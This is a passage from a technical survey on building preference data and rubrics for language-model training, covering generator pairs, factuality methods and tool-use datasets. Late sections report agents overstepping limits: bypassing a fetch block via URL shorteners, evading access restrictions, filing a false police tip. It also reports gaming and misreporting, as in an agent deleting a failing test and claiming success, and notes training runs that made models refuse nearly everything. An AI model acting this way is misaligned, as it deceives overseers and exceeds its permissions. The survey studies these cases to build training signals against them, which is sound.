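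The test covers only students of 7 to 8 billion parameters and instructs them to reply with just a short answer, so they can't defend it. It also counts only switches from right to wrong, so the student with reversed labels might have scored 0.6% by rarely changing any answer, right or wrong. That student had also learned to prefer the answers of a very weak model, so reversing the labels helps locate the cause but isn't a remedy. Still, the rise from 12% to 32% is large, and only a test of the trained model would have revealed it.

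### Guessing the label from the format

Some differences between two generators are easy to see. Curci and colleagues worked out how much a single one gives away when the same model writes every chosen answer. Suppose that model uses a shortcut feature, such as a bulleted list, in a share $p_c$ of its answers, and the model behind the rejected answers uses it in a share $p_r$. Someone who can see only this feature picks the answer that has it, and tosses a coin when both or neither do. If the two answers are independent, the guess is right with probability

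$$p_c(1-p_r) + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[p_c\,p_r + (1-p_c)(1-p_r)\bigr] = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(p_c - p_r)$$

The first term covers pairs in which only the chosen answer has a list, and the bracket covers the ties. If lists appear in 80% of chosen answers and 30% of rejected ones, the first term is $0.8 \times 0.7 = 0.56$. Both answers have a list in 24% of pairs and neither does in 14%. Guessing gets half of these ties right, which adds 0.19 and brings the total to 75%. If lists are more common in the rejected answers, picking the answer without one works equally well.

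Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't change this figure. Checking only the dataset as a whole can also miss the problem. If lists appeared in 80% of strong-model answers and 30% of weak-model answers to maths prompts, and the reverse held for an equal number of advice prompts, lists would predict nothing overall but would still predict 75% of the labels within each prompt type. Using many generators helps because the difference varies between pairs of models and can average out. It won't average out if stronger models generally share the feature, as they do with length.

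To test this, Curci and colleagues used the preference prompts for a 1-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model. Training on the original data, in which a judge ranked answers from many models, raised the model's average on four benchmarks by 4.8 points, while training on data from single pairs of generators lowered it by 0.14 points on average. They saw the same pattern in six other student models with up to 8 billion parameters. The single-pair students improved at telling chosen answers from rejected ones by about 27 percentage points more than the others, but this didn't carry over to the benchmarks, as would be expected if they had learned a shortcut.

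Length alone does not seem to explain the poor results. The chosen answer was longer in about 82% of the Qwen3 pairs, compared with 55% of the original data. But students trained on pairs from two Olmo 2 models also did poorly, and the chosen answer was longer in less than half of those pairs. On school maths problems, a simple classifier using only formatting, such as bold text and hash marks, could tell chosen answers from rejected ones fairly well for one pair of Olmo 2 models and perfectly for another pair of generators.

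The original data used both a variety of generators and a judge, so either could explain its advantage. Curci and colleagues therefore drew answers from nine models and ranked the models by benchmark scores instead of using a judge. This beat the single pairs for three of four students, raising one student's average gain from 0.82 to 2.00 points and another's from 0.55 to 1.45. The fourth didn't benefit, and the results remained well below those for the judged data. Variety seems to explain part of the difference, and the judge may well explain much of the rest.

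*AIR* offers some independent support. He and colleagues paired the student's own answers with answers from other models. When each source could supply either the chosen or the rejected answer, the average score on three benchmarks was 29.39. It fell to 23.37 when the student's answers were always chosen and to 15.88 when they were always rejected.

These results conflict with those of Geng and colleagues, who found that data from one pair of generators matched judged data for both Tülu 3 and a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model (55.0 against 54.8 for the latter). The students, generators and benchmarks all differed, and no experiment has isolated which difference matters. Ai2's own comparison is closer to Geng's result, with 57.6 for size-based pairs and 57.4 for judged ones. A developer can avoid the question by using both kinds of pairs, as Ai2 did.

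### What makes a pair hard

Advice to use wide quality gaps seems to contradict advice to use hard negatives. Much of the conflict disappears once "hard" has a definite meaning, and researchers use at least three:

| Meaning of "hard" | Example | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Close in quality | Two correct explanations of compound interest, one slightly clearer | Ratings by annotators or a judge model |
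| Close in wording | The same working, ending in 1,102.50 or 1,100 | Share of words in common |
| Beyond the model's ability | Two proofs, one with a flaw the model can't detect | Loss on the pair after training on other pairs |

The two interest answers are close in wording but far apart in quality, because one of them is wrong. In Ai2's disappointing judged pairs, different models wrote the two answers, but the answers were too similar in quality. Ai2's results are therefore evidence against pairs that are close in quality, not against small edits that break an important criterion. Training on such edits can, however, make the right answer less likely along with the wrong one.

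Pairs close in quality often have unreliable labels. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, sorted pairs from Anthropic's 2022 data by the gap between a reward model's scores for the two answers, and had GPT-4 judge 512 of the pairs 12 times each. GPT-4's judgments matched the original labels 83% of the time in the fifth with the widest gaps, and less than half the time in the fifth with the narrowest. Reward models trained without the narrow-gap pairs did better. But the labels came from crowdworkers with loose instructions, and a rubric that explained how to decide close cases might have made some of those pairs usable.

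### How wide the gap should be

Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets from every pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models and had GPT-4o rate a sample of each model's answers from 1 to 5. Students did better as the average gap between the paired models' ratings grew to about 0.55 points, but wider gaps made no difference. Two of the datasets used the 72B model's answers as the chosen ones and the 32B or 14B model's as the rejected ones, and training on them left the student worse than before. The probabilities of both answers fell during training. Since both were far better than anything the student would write, Geng and colleagues suspect the student was learning to avoid good answers.

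Models of different sizes can also differ in other ways that harm training. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* reports that training a Qwen3-8B student to prefer a 7-billion-parameter search model's answers over those of its 3-billion-parameter sibling lowered the student's score on a question-answering test by 1.3 points. The researchers suspect that the two search models were trained on tasks of different difficulty, and so differed in more than quality.

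He and colleagues found that performance peaked at a moderate gap instead of leveling off as the gap grew. On a scale from 0 to 9, pairs with a gap of 2 or 3 beat those with a gap of 1 by 1.29 points and those with a gap of 4 or more by 5.42. They also found that prompts on which several models earned similar scores made better training data than prompts on which the scores varied widely. They trained the same Tülu 3 student model as Geng and colleagues, so the choice of student can't explain why the two results differ.

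Part of this may come from how the gaps were measured. Geng's 0.55 is an average over a whole dataset, in which the smaller model sometimes gives the better answer, while the gaps in *AIR* apply to single pairs. A dataset with a modest average gap could consist mostly of the moderate pairs that *AIR* favours. But Olmo 3's success with a 32B and a 0.6B model suggests that very wide gaps don't always hurt. It is unclear whether wide gaps are harmful in themselves or only when the rejected answers are so bad that they can be identified by crude features.

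Researchers also disagree about how good the chosen answer needs to be. Pan et al. found that better chosen answers consistently improved the student even when the gap stayed the same, whereas changing the rejected answers made little difference. He et al. also found that better chosen answers helped. With similar gaps, pairs whose chosen answer scored at least 8 did 9.35 points better than pairs whose chosen answer scored 6 or less. Geng et al. found that chosen answers much worse than the student's own limited the gain, but that going far beyond the student's level helped little.

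These findings are partly compatible. An answer that scores 6 may be worse than what the student would write, in which case all three studies would imply a weaker result. Pan and colleagues also acknowledge that a model learns nothing from DPO when the chosen and rejected answers are nearly the same. Ai2's pairs had this problem before it made the rejected answers worse and gained two points. The quality of the rejected answer seems to matter until the gap is clear, and much less after that. The studies still disagree about whether it is worth using chosen answers far better than the student's own. One possible reason is that *AIR* relied heavily on chat benchmarks, where a judge model can reward polish, while most of Geng's benchmarks had right and wrong answers.

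*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* studies pairs that are hard in the third sense. The researchers ran DPO on half of a dataset, measured the loss on each pair in the other half, and called the pairs with the highest loss difficult. Models from different families learned the pairs in much the same order. Among Qwen 2.5 models, a 3-billion-parameter model did best when trained on the easiest 64% of the data, and a 14-billion-parameter model did best on the easiest 81%. Training on only the easier half of UltraFeedback raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, by 9 to 16 percentage points over ordinary DPO.

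Developers can still include subtle errors, since a subtle error that the student can learn to recognise has a low loss by this measure. The right cut-off depends on the student, so filtering for a small model discards pairs that a larger one could use. Filtering by loss could also remove important rules that rarely come up. If only a few pairs in a dataset concern toxins that survive cooking, a model trained on the other half may get the leftover-rice pair wrong, and the filter would discard it as too difficult. Developers can protect such pairs by checking which criteria they test before removing them, but that requires written criteria, which size-based labels don't have.

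## Pairs for factual questions: labelling single claims

Ai2's pairs have one label for each whole answer, which is often too coarse for factual questions. The better answer can contain false sentences and the worse one can contain true ones, but DPO pushes up the probability of every sentence in the chosen answer and pushes down the probability of every sentence in the rejected one.

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, label each sentence and leave the misleading ones out of the loss. Suppose a user asks who Marie Curie was, and the chosen answer is better but imperfect:

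| Answer | Sentence | True? | Plain DPO | Mask-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | She grew up in Warsaw | Yes | Up | Up |
| Chosen | She shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics | Yes | Up | Up |
| Chosen | She died in 1936 (it was 1934) | No | Up | Left out |
| Rejected | She studied in Paris | Yes | Down | Left out |
| Rejected | She won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1921 (it was 1911) | No | Down | Down |
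| Rejected | She discovered uranium | No | Down | Down |

Plain DPO pushes two of the six sentences the wrong way. Mask-DPO can drop them because the log-ratio of an answer is the sum of the log-ratios of its sentences. For a sentence $s_i$ that follows the earlier sentences $s_{<i}$, let

$$\ell_i = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_i \mid x, s_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_i \mid x, s_{<i})}$$

The masked loss is then

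$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\Bigl(\beta\sum_{\substack{i\,\in\,\text{chosen}\\ \text{true}}}\ell_i \;-\; \beta\sum_{\substack{j\,\in\,\text{rejected}\\ \text{false}}}\ell_j\Bigr)$$

The omitted sentences stay in the text that later sentences follow, so the model still sees them as context.

### What the mask gained

Gu and colleagues took 8,046 questions on 2,682 topics and sampled 32 answers to each from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A checking model called ANAH-v2 labelled every sentence. For each question, the answer with the highest share of acceptable sentences became the chosen answer, and the one with the lowest became the rejected answer. They tested the trained models on 177 questions about other topics, using ANAH-v2 again and also FactScore, which splits an answer into single claims and checks each against a reference text.

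| Model | Score from ANAH-v2 | Score from FactScore |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B before training | 49.2% | 19.4% |
| Llama 8B with plain DPO | 68.4% | 23.4% |
| Llama 8B with Mask-DPO | 77.5% | 25.6% |
| Llama 70B, no extra training | 53.4% | 21.9% |

Masking beat plain DPO by nine points on ANAH-v2 but only two on FactScore. ANAH-v2 had also labelled the training data, so a model that learned to make errors ANAH-v2 misses would score well on it. The FactScore result is therefore a safer guide to the size of the effect.

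On biographies, a task outside the training data, the model's FactScore rose from 30.3% to 39.4%. False claims per biography fell from 31.6 to 15.2 on average, but true claims also fell, from 16.8 to 12.2, so part of the improvement came from writing less. Training also lowered the model's score on the MATH benchmark from 52.7% to 47.7%, while its scores on two other benchmarks improved.

In ablations using a third of the data, training with one question on each of 2,682 topics led to a score of 69.0%, while three questions on each of 894 topics led to 65.0%, so variety of topics matters more than the number of questions per topic. The source of the answers mattered even more. When another model, InternLM2-7B, wrote both answers, the score was 59.4%. When Llama wrote the chosen answers with a reference document and the rejected answers without one, the score dropped to 39.4%, well below where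 the model had started. The model trained on these pairs wrote far more true sentences than before, but also nearly three times as many false ones.

### Why better-informed answers can make a model less accurate

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) had Llama-2 7B write biographies with and without retrieved documents. Those written with retrieval scored 55.4% on FactScore, against 39.1% for those written without it. But when they trained the model with DPO to prefer the retrieval-aided biographies to the unaided ones, it scored only 23.5%. When they used only pairs of unaided biographies, ranked by FactScore, it scored 41.6%.

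Their explanation is that the retrieved facts were new to the model, so DPO rewards it for stating things it has no basis for. This habit carries over to people whose biographies it hasn't seen. The documents also change the style of the chosen answers, which the model can wrongly learn to imitate.

Sampling a model's own answers and ranking them by the accuracy of their claims goes back to Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*. They sampled ten short biographies of each of 296 people, scored them with FactScore against Wikipedia, and made a pair from every two with unequal scores. After DPO on these pairs, Llama-2 7B's false claims per biography fell from 5.2 to 2.0, and its true claims rose from 12.2 to 17.1. To test whether the model had only learned to score well on FactScore, the researchers hired people to check the answers of a Llama-1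 model trained in the same way. The human checkers rated its biographies 85% accurate, up from 58% before DPO.

Tian and colleagues also scored claims without a source. They turned each claim into a question, had a model answer it 20 times, and used the share of answers that matched the most common one as the score. This cut false claims about as much as scoring with a source, but it did not add true ones. The score measures consistency, so a wrong answer that the model gives every time gets the highest score.

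FLAME extended the method to a general assistant. A model first sorted prompts into those that need facts and those that don't, such as a request for a story about a pig that goes to the moon. Lin and colleagues made factual pairs only for the first kind, and added ordinary pairs for instruction following. They also tried to exempt sentences like "Of course" from fact-checking, but accuracy fell because the filter made too many mistakes.

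### Accurate answers to a different question

A model can raise its share of true claims by changing the subject. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025), also from Meta, gives an example from an early experiment. When asked who Leon Wildes was, the model replied that he was an immigration attorney and then listed correct facts about immigration law.

Their method uses RL with a reward that has three parts. If an answer contains $T$ claims, of which web evidence supports $F$, the reward is

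$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda\log(1+F) + \mu\,b$$

The first term rewards accuracy, the second detail, and the third relevance and quality. In the third, $b$ is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. For comparison, the researchers also ran DPO on pairs ranked by accuracy, in which the two answers differed in length by no more than 10%. The table shows averages over six tests. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's.

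| Training | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Llama 8B) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| DPO on accuracy | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| RL, accuracy only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| RL, accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| RL, accuracy and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| RL, all three | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |

The fourth row has the best factual scores and the lowest win rate, because the model padded its answers with true but general statements. Only the two versions with a relevance term and little or no weight on detail beat the original model. Chen and colleagues chose the one without the detail term as their main model. The DPO row shows that matching lengths doesn't prevent the problem.

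In the strongest test of this line of work, *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) rebuilt five methods, including FLAME and Meta's RL method but not Mask-DPO. None fully matched its published results. They reproduced FLAME's gain in accuracy, but their FLAME model won only 37.7% of comparisons on general helpfulness, compared with 51.2% in the original paper.

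The researchers then trained one Llama 8B model with each method and compared them on four shared tests. No method was substantially better than the untrained model. One method, FAITH, had the highest share of supported claims on biographies, but it did so by producing one-sentence answers that averaged 0.4 supported claims. Some methods produced long answers, about two fifths of which contained true claims that didn't address the prompt.

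This casts some doubt on gains that only one group has measured, using its own checker, such as Mask-DPO's. It doesn't refute the earlier results, because the team trained small add-on layers instead of the whole model and gave Meta's method a tenth of its original training.

### What a factual rubric has to settle

Mask-DPO keeps or drops whole sentences, so it can't separate the true and false parts of "Curie grew up in Warsaw and discovered uranium." Gu and colleagues expect labels on clauses or phrases to work better, but know of no checker that provides them. Splitting answers into claims also introduces errors. Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore, the checker in Meta's reward, twice on the same answers and got identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the answers. A rubric should require each claim to make sense alone, with names in place of pronouns, and should say that opinions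 and pleasantries aren't claims.

**Verdicts.** Evidence can support a claim, contradict it or leave it unresolved, and checkers differ in how they treat the last case. ANAH-v2 and VeriScore count an unsupported claim as an error, so a true but obscure claim gets the same label as an invented one. ANAH-v2 also accepts sentences without facts, which rewards padding. In Gu's published example, the original model described a hei-tiki, a Māori pendant, as carved from greenstone and worn by women. The trained model left out both details and ended with a line about hoping the answer had helped. With a masked loss, a better option is to exclude both unresolved claims and sentences without facts.

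A rubric has to name the source used to check claims and, for facts that change, the date. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against the person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, the share of supported claims fell by about 20 percentage points and the ranking of the methods changed. The article passages supported only two fifths of the claims that the search results had supported.

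All the scores above count errors equally, though a wrong dose can injure someone and a wrong middle name rarely matters. NVIDIA already told annotators in its 2025 guidelines to judge mistakes by their effect. The simplest way to do this with claim labels is to use two or three severity levels, with the highest reserved for errors that could cause harm or that change the answer to the user's question. A response with an error at that level should lose the comparison, however many minor facts it gets right.

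The checker will still make mistakes, more often when it rejects a claim than when it accepts one. Two of Amatya's team labelled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Where the two agreed with each other, they confirmed 97% of the claims VeriScore had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. If a checker like that labelled the rejected answer in a pair, about a third of the "false" claims that training pushed down would have had support, which is the problem masking was meant to prevent. It is safer to push down only claims that the evidence contradicts, and to have a person check a sample of them.

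### Ten claims, five claims or "I don't know"

Suppose one answer makes ten equally important claims, one of them false. A second makes five, all true. A third is an honest "I don't know". Each wins under a reasonable rubric:

| Answer | True claims minus false ones | Share of claims that are true | No false claims, and the shorter answer wins a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten claims, one false | **8** | 90% | Fails |
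| Five claims, all true | 5 | **100%** | Passes |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0%, as there are none | **Passes, and is shortest** |

The third rubric combines two published rules. The first, from HelpSteer2's guidelines, breaks ties in favour of the shorter answer. The second is the RL reward in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025), which is 1 if nothing in the answer contradicts the retrieved documents and 0 otherwise. That reward alone gives the same score to an answer with five true claims and an answer with none. A penalty for drifting away from its original behaviour stops the model from always declining to answer. In tests with Qwen3-8B, the rate of false claims in long answers fell by 39%, and the model kept nearly as many correct claims. A graded reward based on VeriScore reduced errors less and lowered the score on a test of general helpfulness by 22.8%,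 compared with 1.4% for the binary reward.

The choice between the three answers depends on how bad a false claim is, and a rubric can state that as a number.

### A price for wrong answers

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models guess because most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong one or "I don't know". A guess can then only help. They propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ with each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$. For a model that is right with probability $p$, the expected score from answering is

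$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. A threshold of 50% makes a mistake cost 1 point, 75% makes it cost 3, and 90% makes it cost 9. (The paper's text gives 2 for the middle case, but its formula gives 3.)

The rule changes which models look good. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the research, gives results for two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last three columns rescore them per 100 questions:

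| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | No penalty | $t$ = 50% | $t$ = 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | 24 | −51 | −201 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | 22 | −4 | −56 |

The older o4-mini scores higher only when wrong answers carry no penalty. With either penalty, both models would have scored higher by declining every question, although nobody had told them about a penalty.

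If the same rule is applied to each claim, the result of the earlier comparison depends on the threshold. At 75%, the ten-claim answer scores 9 − 3 = 6 and beats the five-claim answer. At 80% the two tie, and at 90% the ten-claim answer scores 0 and loses. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) uses essentially the same rule in RL. Its reward subtracts a fixed amount for every claim, true or false, and that amount serves as $t$. Scoring the answer as a whole is harsher, because if one false claim makes the entire answer wrong, the ten-claim answer scores −3 at a threshold of 75%, which is worse than "I don't know".

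Preference pairs alone don't encode the size of the penalty for a wrong answer. A right answer ranks above "I don't know", which ranks above a wrong answer, at every threshold above zero, whether a mistake loses 1 point or 9. A developer can build the threshold into the data by having the model answer each question, say, 20 times and checking the results against a key. If the model is right more than 75% of the time, a right answer is chosen over "I don't know". Otherwise, "I don't know" is chosen over one of the wrong answers. These labels go out of date as the model improves.

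Setting the threshold in the prompt only partly works. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that, without instructions, Gemma 27B answered unless its confidence was below about 39%. When the prompt stated a threshold, the model declined to answer more often as the threshold rose, but it gave its own confidence only about two thirds of the weight it should have.

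Training can also make a model decline too often. KnowRL, another of the five methods that Amatya and colleagues rebuilt, gives 2 points for a right answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering has a higher expected score than declining only when the model's confidence is above 67%. Several of their training runs produced a model that refused nearly everything. Developers should therefore report how often a model declines alongside its accuracy.

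### One changed fact

The factual negative that should teach most is a sound answer with one detail changed:

| Change | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Curie won the chemistry prize in 1911 | Curie won the chemistry prize in 1921 |
| Name | She shared the 1903 prize with Pierre Curie and Henri Becquerel | She shared the 1903 prize with Pierre Curie and Ernest Rutherford |
| Attribution | The Curies discovered polonium | Becquerel discovered polonium |

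Any sentences before the change have the same log-ratio in both answers, so they cancel out of the DPO margin and the training signal comes only from the changed detail and what follows it. Gu and colleagues sampled their rejected answers instead of editing them, so the support for editing facts comes from this reasoning and from Xu's similar results in maths. Here too, training may make the right answer less likely along with the wrong one.

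The wrong details can come from the model's own 20 attempts. If several attempts date the chemistry prize to 1921, the rejected answer should use that date. The right date should also appear in some attempts. If it never does, the pair trains the model to assert something it hasn't learned, as FLAME's retrieval-aided pairs did.

Pairs like these don't discourage vague answers. "Curie won major prizes for her work" contains no error, so a model can avoid every mistake in the table by writing sentences like it. Mask-DPO can't correct this, because it discards any pair whose rejected answer has no false sentence. A developer also needs unmasked pairs in which a specific, correct answer beats a vague or irrelevant one. FLAME's results support mixing the two kinds. A model trained on factual pairs alone had a FactScore of 47.1% on biographies and won 40.8% of helpfulness comparisons against a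 model trained only to follow instructions. When the same starting model was trained on both kinds of pair, its FactScore was 44.9% and it won 51.7% of the comparisons.

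## Pairs for tool use: NVIDIA's When2Call

Like a false sentence, a wrong tool call can misinform the user, but it can also book a meeting at the wrong time or delete a file. A developer gives a model tools by describing each tool and its parameters (the details the tool needs to run) in the prompt. The model can then write a call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and fills in its parameters. Ordinary software runs the call and returns the result for the model to use in its reply.

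Most public training data for tool use shows a model calling a suitable tool. NVIDIA's *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) provides a test and a training set for cases where no suitable tool exists or the user has left out a needed detail.

### Four possible moves

A model with tools can call one, ask for a missing detail, say it can't help, or answer directly. Every question in When2Call needs a tool, for instance to get live information or search a database, so a direct answer is always made up.

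Ross and colleagues started from questions with known correct calls. The training questions came from APIGen, a synthetic dataset, and the test questions from a human-written part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a standard test of tool use. An open model, Mixtral 8x22B, first removed questions that a knowledgeable model could answer without a tool. The researchers then made up to three versions of each remaining question. The requests below are invented, for a tool that can only create calendar events:

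| Request | Right move | How the researchers made this kind of question |
|---|---|---|
| Book a half-hour call with Priya on 12 January at 3 pm New York time | Call the tool | Kept the original question and its call |
| Book a half-hour call with Priya on 12 January | Ask for the time | Picked a required parameter and had Mixtral remove it from the question |
| Which of my calls with Priya ran over last month? | Say it can't help | Had Mixtral write a related question that the tool can't answer |

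When2Call removes a parameter only if the tool requires at least two, to avoid empty questions such as "What is the current stock price?" Its unanswerable questions stay close to the tool's subject, which makes them harder than BFCL's mismatches, where the tools often have little to do with the question.

Mixtral also wrote the wrong answers. For the direct answer, its instructions were to guess any missing information and leave out disclaimers about accuracy. Each preference pair uses the right move as the chosen answer and a random one of the three wrong moves as the rejected answer. If the user gave no time for the call, the chosen answer asks for one, and the rejected answer might be a booking at an invented time.

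These pairs teach a model which type of response to choose but not how to fill in a tool call. Ross and colleagues therefore added an equal number of pairs that contrast correct tool calls with corrupted versions that omit a required parameter, contain a wrong value, or include only some of the calls the request needed.

The researchers checked 50 questions labeled unanswerable and found faults in nine, including three that a model could partly answer without a tool. One BFCL question asks for a forecast of tree growth in Yellowstone National Park, and a vague reply that the trees will grow moderately isn't clearly false.

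### What preference training gained

Ross and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model in three ways: SFT on ordinary tool-use data, SFT with When2Call examples added, and ordinary SFT followed by preference training on When2Call pairs. The preference training used reward-aware preference optimization, a method related to DPO. The table shows how often each model gave the right move a higher probability than the other three.

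| Right move | Ordinary SFT | SFT with When2Call | SFT, then preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the tool | 97% | 88% | 77% |
| Ask for a detail | 27% | 71% | 64% |
| Say it can't help | 17% | 40% | 66% |

The ordinary model called tools far too readily. SFT and preference training on When2Call both largely corrected this. Preference training did better than SFT only on questions that the model couldn't answer, and did worse on the other two kinds of question.

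Preference training has a clearer advantage on other measures. When the models wrote their own answers to 300 of the questions and GPT-4 Turbo classified them, the F1 score was 57.1 after SFT with When2Call and 66.1 after preference training. On BFCL questions that require a correct call, adding When2Call to SFT lowered accuracy from 62.2% to 57.5%, while accuracy was 62.5% after preference training. A 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 57.9% to 51.7% with SFT and to 54.0% with preference training.

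But the training data differed as well as the method. The SFT set had 6,000 When2Call examples and the preference set had 10,500, and only the preference set included damaged calls.

### Six criteria for one booking

When2Call covers only what the model does before any tool has run. A rubric for tool use also has to cover what the model does with the result, and what it does when something stops it. The table applies six criteria to the call with Priya. The user's calendar is on London time, which is five hours ahead of New York in January, so the call should be entered at 8 pm.

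| Criterion | Situation | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a call needed? | The user asks only what 3 pm in New York is in London | Replies "8 pm" | Searches the calendar first |
| Is it permitted? | Another meeting fills the 8 pm slot | Asks which one to keep | Deletes the other meeting and books the call |
| Is it the right tool? | The slot is free | Creates a calendar event | Sets a reminder for 8 pm |
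| Are the arguments right and taken from the user? | The slot is free | Books 8 pm London time | Books 3 pm London time |
| Is the report faithful? | The booking works but Priya's invitation bounces | Reports both | Says that Priya has her invitation |
| Does the model stop when blocked? | The calendar refuses bookings after 6 pm without a manager's approval | Explains this and offers to request approval | Labels the call "personal", which exempts it from the rule |

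The booking at 3 pm London time is a typical hard negative. The call runs without an error, and its number comes from the user's request. Another negative for the same criterion would be an invented email address for Priya. As with any edited negative, the chosen and rejected answers should match in style.

The criteria are listed in the order in which the decisions arise, not in order of importance. Creating a reminder instead of an event is easy to fix, but a deleted meeting may be hard to restore. An answer that takes a forbidden action or gets around a block should lose the comparison even if everything else in it is right.

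False reports of success also occur in practice. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study for the research group Transluce, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with AI coding agents and found severe cases in about 2%. In one, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert to a new format, then announced that the tests were converted. Annotators who saw only the final message would have had no reason to mark it down, so they also need the record of calls and results.

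### Why permission needs its own criterion

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by its Claude models. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used URL shorteners to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. Some cases involved US government websites. According to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide, claiming to recall seeing someone who matched the description.

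Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact, but it has cut live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*).

A rubric without a permission criterion would miss the problem with the URL shorteners. Suppose an agent's fetch tool blocks a page it needs. One answer retrieves the page through a URL shortener and reports its contents accurately. The other tells the user that the tool blocked the request. The first answer makes a useful call with valid arguments and reports truthfully, so it fails only the criteria on permission and stopping. An annotator who had to pick the more helpful answer would probably choose it. Whatever caused Claude's behaviour, a developer who wants a model to stop in such cases needs pairs that reward stopping.

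The behaviour policy can list which actions the model may take freely, which need the user's confirmation and which it must never take. A proposition for the calendar might then be "the assistant asks before moving or deleting an event that the user didn't mention", since "acts within its authority" would be too vague.

### Scoring calls automatically

Two groups published reward models for tool calls in 2025, both named ToolRM. In *ToolRM*, IBM's Agarwal, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2025) first built a test called FC-RewardBench. It has 1,500 requests, each with a correct call and a wrong one produced by one of 25 models. The error is an incorrect parameter value in 43% of the wrong calls, the wrong tool name in 27%, and the wrong number of calls in 16%.

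For training data, Agarwal and colleagues had 11 open models attempt tasks from public datasets and kept the wrong answers, which gave 180,000 examples of mistakes that real models make. They replaced the names of tools and parameters with random strings so that the models couldn't just reproduce answers from their training.

The researchers used the reward model to pick the highest-scoring of 32 attempts by another model at each task. This raised the average of a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on five tests from 39.5% to 64.4%, slightly above the 63.8% that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model got from single attempts. The method was less reliable for tasks that take several turns of conversation, where it lowered the accuracy of one 8-billion-parameter model, Llama-xLAM-2-8b, from 67.0% to 61.6%.

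Li, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *One Model to Critique Them All*, considered IBM's wrong calls too easy for strong reward models. Their own test uses mistakes by seven leading models and includes tasks with several turns. They also published 30,000 training pairs. Five models answered each prompt, and a formula compared every answer with a reference solution:

$$s = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{c}\; \mathbb{1}[\text{same tool}]\cdot\frac{\text{number of matching arguments}}{\text{number of distinct argument names}}$$

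The formula matches each of the $N$ calls in the reference to the most similar call $c$ in the answer. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if both calls use the same tool and 0 otherwise. An answer with the wrong number of calls, or with the same call twice, scores 0. The higher-scoring answer in each pair is the chosen one.

Suppose the booking has four arguments: title, date, time and guest. A tool call that gets only the time wrong scores 3/4, and so does one whose only difference is the title "Priya call" instead of "Call with Priya", although no user would mind that. The formula also gives full marks whenever neither the reference nor the answer contains a tool call, so a false report of success gets the same score as an honest one. The formula is useful for checking the tool and its arguments, but other criteria need a judge.

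Li and colleagues used the pairs to train judge models, which read two answers and a list of six criteria, then pick the better answer. Their best judge, based on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, improved from 57.6% to 71.9% on their test, compared with 64.2% for Claude 4 Sonnet. A judgment counted as correct only if the judge picked the right answer in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. Leaving the criteria out of the training prompts reduced the best judge's score to 68.7%.

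The six criteria cover the use of available tools, tool names, arguments, fabrication, needless calls and needless questions to the user, but none covers permission. A judge that followed them closely might therefore treat asking before deleting the other meeting as needless, and prefer the answer that deletes it without asking.

Datasets of this kind have since become much larger. *TOUMAII* (2026) has 4.5 million tool-calling pairs.

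### Labelling a step or a whole run

A task often takes several tool calls, and a developer can label each step or the whole run. Li and colleagues split runs into steps for training, so both answers in a pair follow the same history and differ only in the model's next step, as in Xu's single-step maths pairs. But a step can look wrong until its consequences appear. For example, searching the calendar may seem needless until it reveals another meeting at 8 pm.

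Step labels are also hard to get. In their test's multi-turn tasks, Li and colleagues found it difficult to pinpoint which call had failed, so they compared all of the model's actions in the turn with the whole reference solution.

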